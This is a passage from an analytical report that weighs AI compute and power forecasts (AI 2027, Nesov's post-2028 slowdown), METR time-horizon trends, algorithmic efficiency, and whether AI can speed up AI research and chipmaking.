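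| World total | 2025, predicted | 2025, estimated | 2026, predicted | 2026, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents (million) | 18 | 15–20 | 40 | 40–45 |
| Power (GW) | 15 | 30 | 29 | 60 |

The compute forecast has been remarkably accurate, but Dean underestimated how much power the chips would need. He assumed 750 watts for each H100-equivalent made in 2025, less than half of what Epoch AI's estimates imply. The build-out also costs more than the $600 billion he expected the world to spend on AI data centres in 2026. AI companies paid the extra cost, which suggests that power and money were less scarce than a sceptic in 2025 might have thought. Dean was also wrong to call it very unlikely that wafer production would limit AI chips before 2028.

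Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's, as its share of all compute rose to between 15% and 20%. OpenAI is roughly on this path. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts having a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW and efficiency rises 1.3-fold a year, OpenAI will have about 18 million H100-equivalents.

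AI 2027 thus passes the test on compute, mainly because it ends before the constraints of the late 2020s take effect. Almost all of the research acceleration behind its most dramatic claims has to come from software. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the leading company's compute roughly doubles, from 7 million to 15 million H100-equivalents, while the speedup in research from AI rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. Chips still matter, since Dean expects experiments to become a bottleneck and to use 35% of the company's compute by the end of 2027.

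The record on capabilities is mixed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Both can be right, because the first covers 2025 and the second relies on evidence from 2026. But capabilities lagged in 2025 even though compute was on schedule, so a correct compute forecast does not guarantee that the accompanying capability forecast is correct.

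Later forecasters expect slower growth after 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's work and projects that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV lithography machines is limited. Dean expected wafer production to limit growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, asked what happens to training when budgets stop rising. GPT-4's training system in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s. Nesov expected OpenAI's Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages in 2026, about 160 times as much computing power, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year. (Abilene's 824 MW of computing equipment in late 2026 is enough for about 390,000 B200s.)

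Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of the growth comes from higher spending, which rises 2.35-fold a year on this trend. A training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off in 2028, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year from then on. After increasing about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, it would take until about 2050 to increase 2,000-fold again.

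Training text would run short at the same time. Mixture-of-experts models need more training data than ordinary ones. Nesov estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained on the 2028 system, activating 3% of its weights for each token, would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to train on each one 14 times, close to the point where repetition stops helping. Nesov also doubted that training models to reason on problems with checkable answers would create new abilities, and suspected that it mostly drew out what the underlying model could already do.

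Readers disputed the size of the slowdown. One, using the same breakdown as Dean, expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, a combined 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Another pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, which would make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

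AI progress would also slow later than compute growth. One commenter expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, partly because researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the compute they have.

### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Nesov described what happens to compute but not how much less capable AI would be. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

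Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Second, developers improve algorithms by running experiments, so progress in algorithms also depends on compute. New ideas get harder to find, which means that experiments have to keep growing to sustain a steady pace. If training and experiments grow together, the result is:

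growth in time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth in compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The time horizon rises by e percent when training compute rises 1%, and algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute. The estimates are e = 0.454 and r = 0.95. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows e(1 + r) = 0.89 times as fast as compute. When compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon therefore doubles every 6.8 months, very close to the measured trend. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

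To test the first part, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same algorithms for every size. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope across families and benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

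They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the slight flattening is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

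The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers changes little, since with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would still cut growth in time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model also assumes that AI systems could not do enough research to replace missing compute.

### METR's faster trend

Part of this forecast is already out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At this pace, models would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027.

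In the model above, a 3.6-month doubling would require compute to grow almost 14-fold a year. No large developer's compute has grown that fast. Either each unit of compute now yields more progress than before 2025, or something other than compute is driving the acceleration. The next table shows the effect of slower compute growth under the original estimates and under a recalibrated model, in which fourfold growth in compute gives METR's new doubling time.

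| Growth in a developer's compute per year | Doubling time, original estimates | Doubling time, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5 | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| 1.8 | 16 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.5 | 23 months | 12 months |

If compute growth immediately dropped to 1.5-fold a year, the recalibrated model would predict a one-month time horizon in mid-2029, and the original model would predict it in late 2031. Neither is a good prediction for the next two years, because leading developers' compute is still growing quickly. The table is more useful for the 2030s.

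The recalibration may be too generous. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026 that also put growth at tenfold a year, attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by attempting tasks and getting a score. Developers had started with little compute for this kind of training, so they could scale it up much faster than their total compute. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of that total. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet, but the gain from reinforcement learning has the same kind of limit as the gain from longer training runs.

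Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of capability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but plausible errors could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions the statistical method and fits alternative models to the same data.

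A more serious objection is that METR's tasks may not represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. If the gap were constant, a factor of 33 would put real work about 18 months behind METR's trend at the current pace. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the horizon for real work may be growing more slowly.

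### Can better algorithms replace compute?

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which might make a slowdown in chip production seem unimportant.

The estimate shows that existing capabilities quickly become cheaper, which affects how many people can use them. It is weaker evidence about new capabilities. Part of the fall in price comes from hardware, and dividing out the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar leaves a factor of about 9. Some of the rest comes from small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones, which must be trained first. Estimates of how fast algorithms reduce training compute are lower. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2-fold to 37-fold.

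A 3.5-fold annual improvement in algorithms contributes nearly as much as a fourfold increase in compute, and together they increase effective compute 14-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 9.3-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.8 times as fast as they improve now.

AI may already have sped up research by about that much at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The public can't check this finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

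Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such an acceleration requires. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, then:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

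If the compute available for experiments stays the same, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises that estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speedup from the company's internal models.

This equation is the main point of disagreement with Whitfill and colleagues, whose model gives extra labour no effect. If Cotra is right, AI researchers can compensate for scarce compute, but each further doubling of speed takes four times as much labour, and running more AI researchers also uses compute. If labour can't replace experiments, AI researchers will soon have more ideas than they can test.

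Anthropic's acceleration does not settle this, because the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time. A better test would be to study a developer whose AI systems kept improving while its compute grew slowly. If its algorithms still improved at the faster rate for a year or two, forecasters could worry much less about chips and power.

### Can AI speed up chipmaking?

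AI could also ease the shortage directly. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe three feedback loops. AI can improve AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories, robots and power plants. Each of these produces more or better AI, which can do more of the same work. A loop accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the output, and fades if it doesn't.

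The Forethought analysis estimates that all three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Much of this comes from software and using far more energy. Improving chip efficiency contributes less, since the central estimate for conventional circuits allows only a few hundred times Rubin's energy efficiency. Energy use could grow more, because sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts, roughly three million times the power that all AI chips sold by the end of 2026 need, and the sun sends far more in other directions.

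These limits are too distant to usefully bound growth over the next decade. They show that growth could resume after a slowdown, but not when. A forecaster needs to know how long each loop takes to complete. Developers can install better software within days, while a new chip design has to go through manufacturing, and a new leading-edge factory takes years to build.

Faster chip design could still greatly reduce the need for electricity. If AI doubled the logarithmic rate of improvement in chip efficiency, efficiency would rise almost twofold a year instead of 1.4-fold. Yearly power additions would then have to grow only 2.7-fold over four years, instead of tenfold, to keep sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, however, chips would use up the estimated 240-fold headroom for efficiency gains in about eight years, and memory would become the limit well before then.

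Even AI 2027 expected research by AI systems to improve chips little before 2028. Dean thought it would raise the average performance of chips made in 2027, for a given area of silicon, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100. The manufacturing schedule explains why. Engineers can already design chips for processes due in 2028, so a much better design that an AI system finished today would add little to the world's computing power before 2029. Chips made to that design would also need the same scarce wafers, memory and lithography machines as any others.
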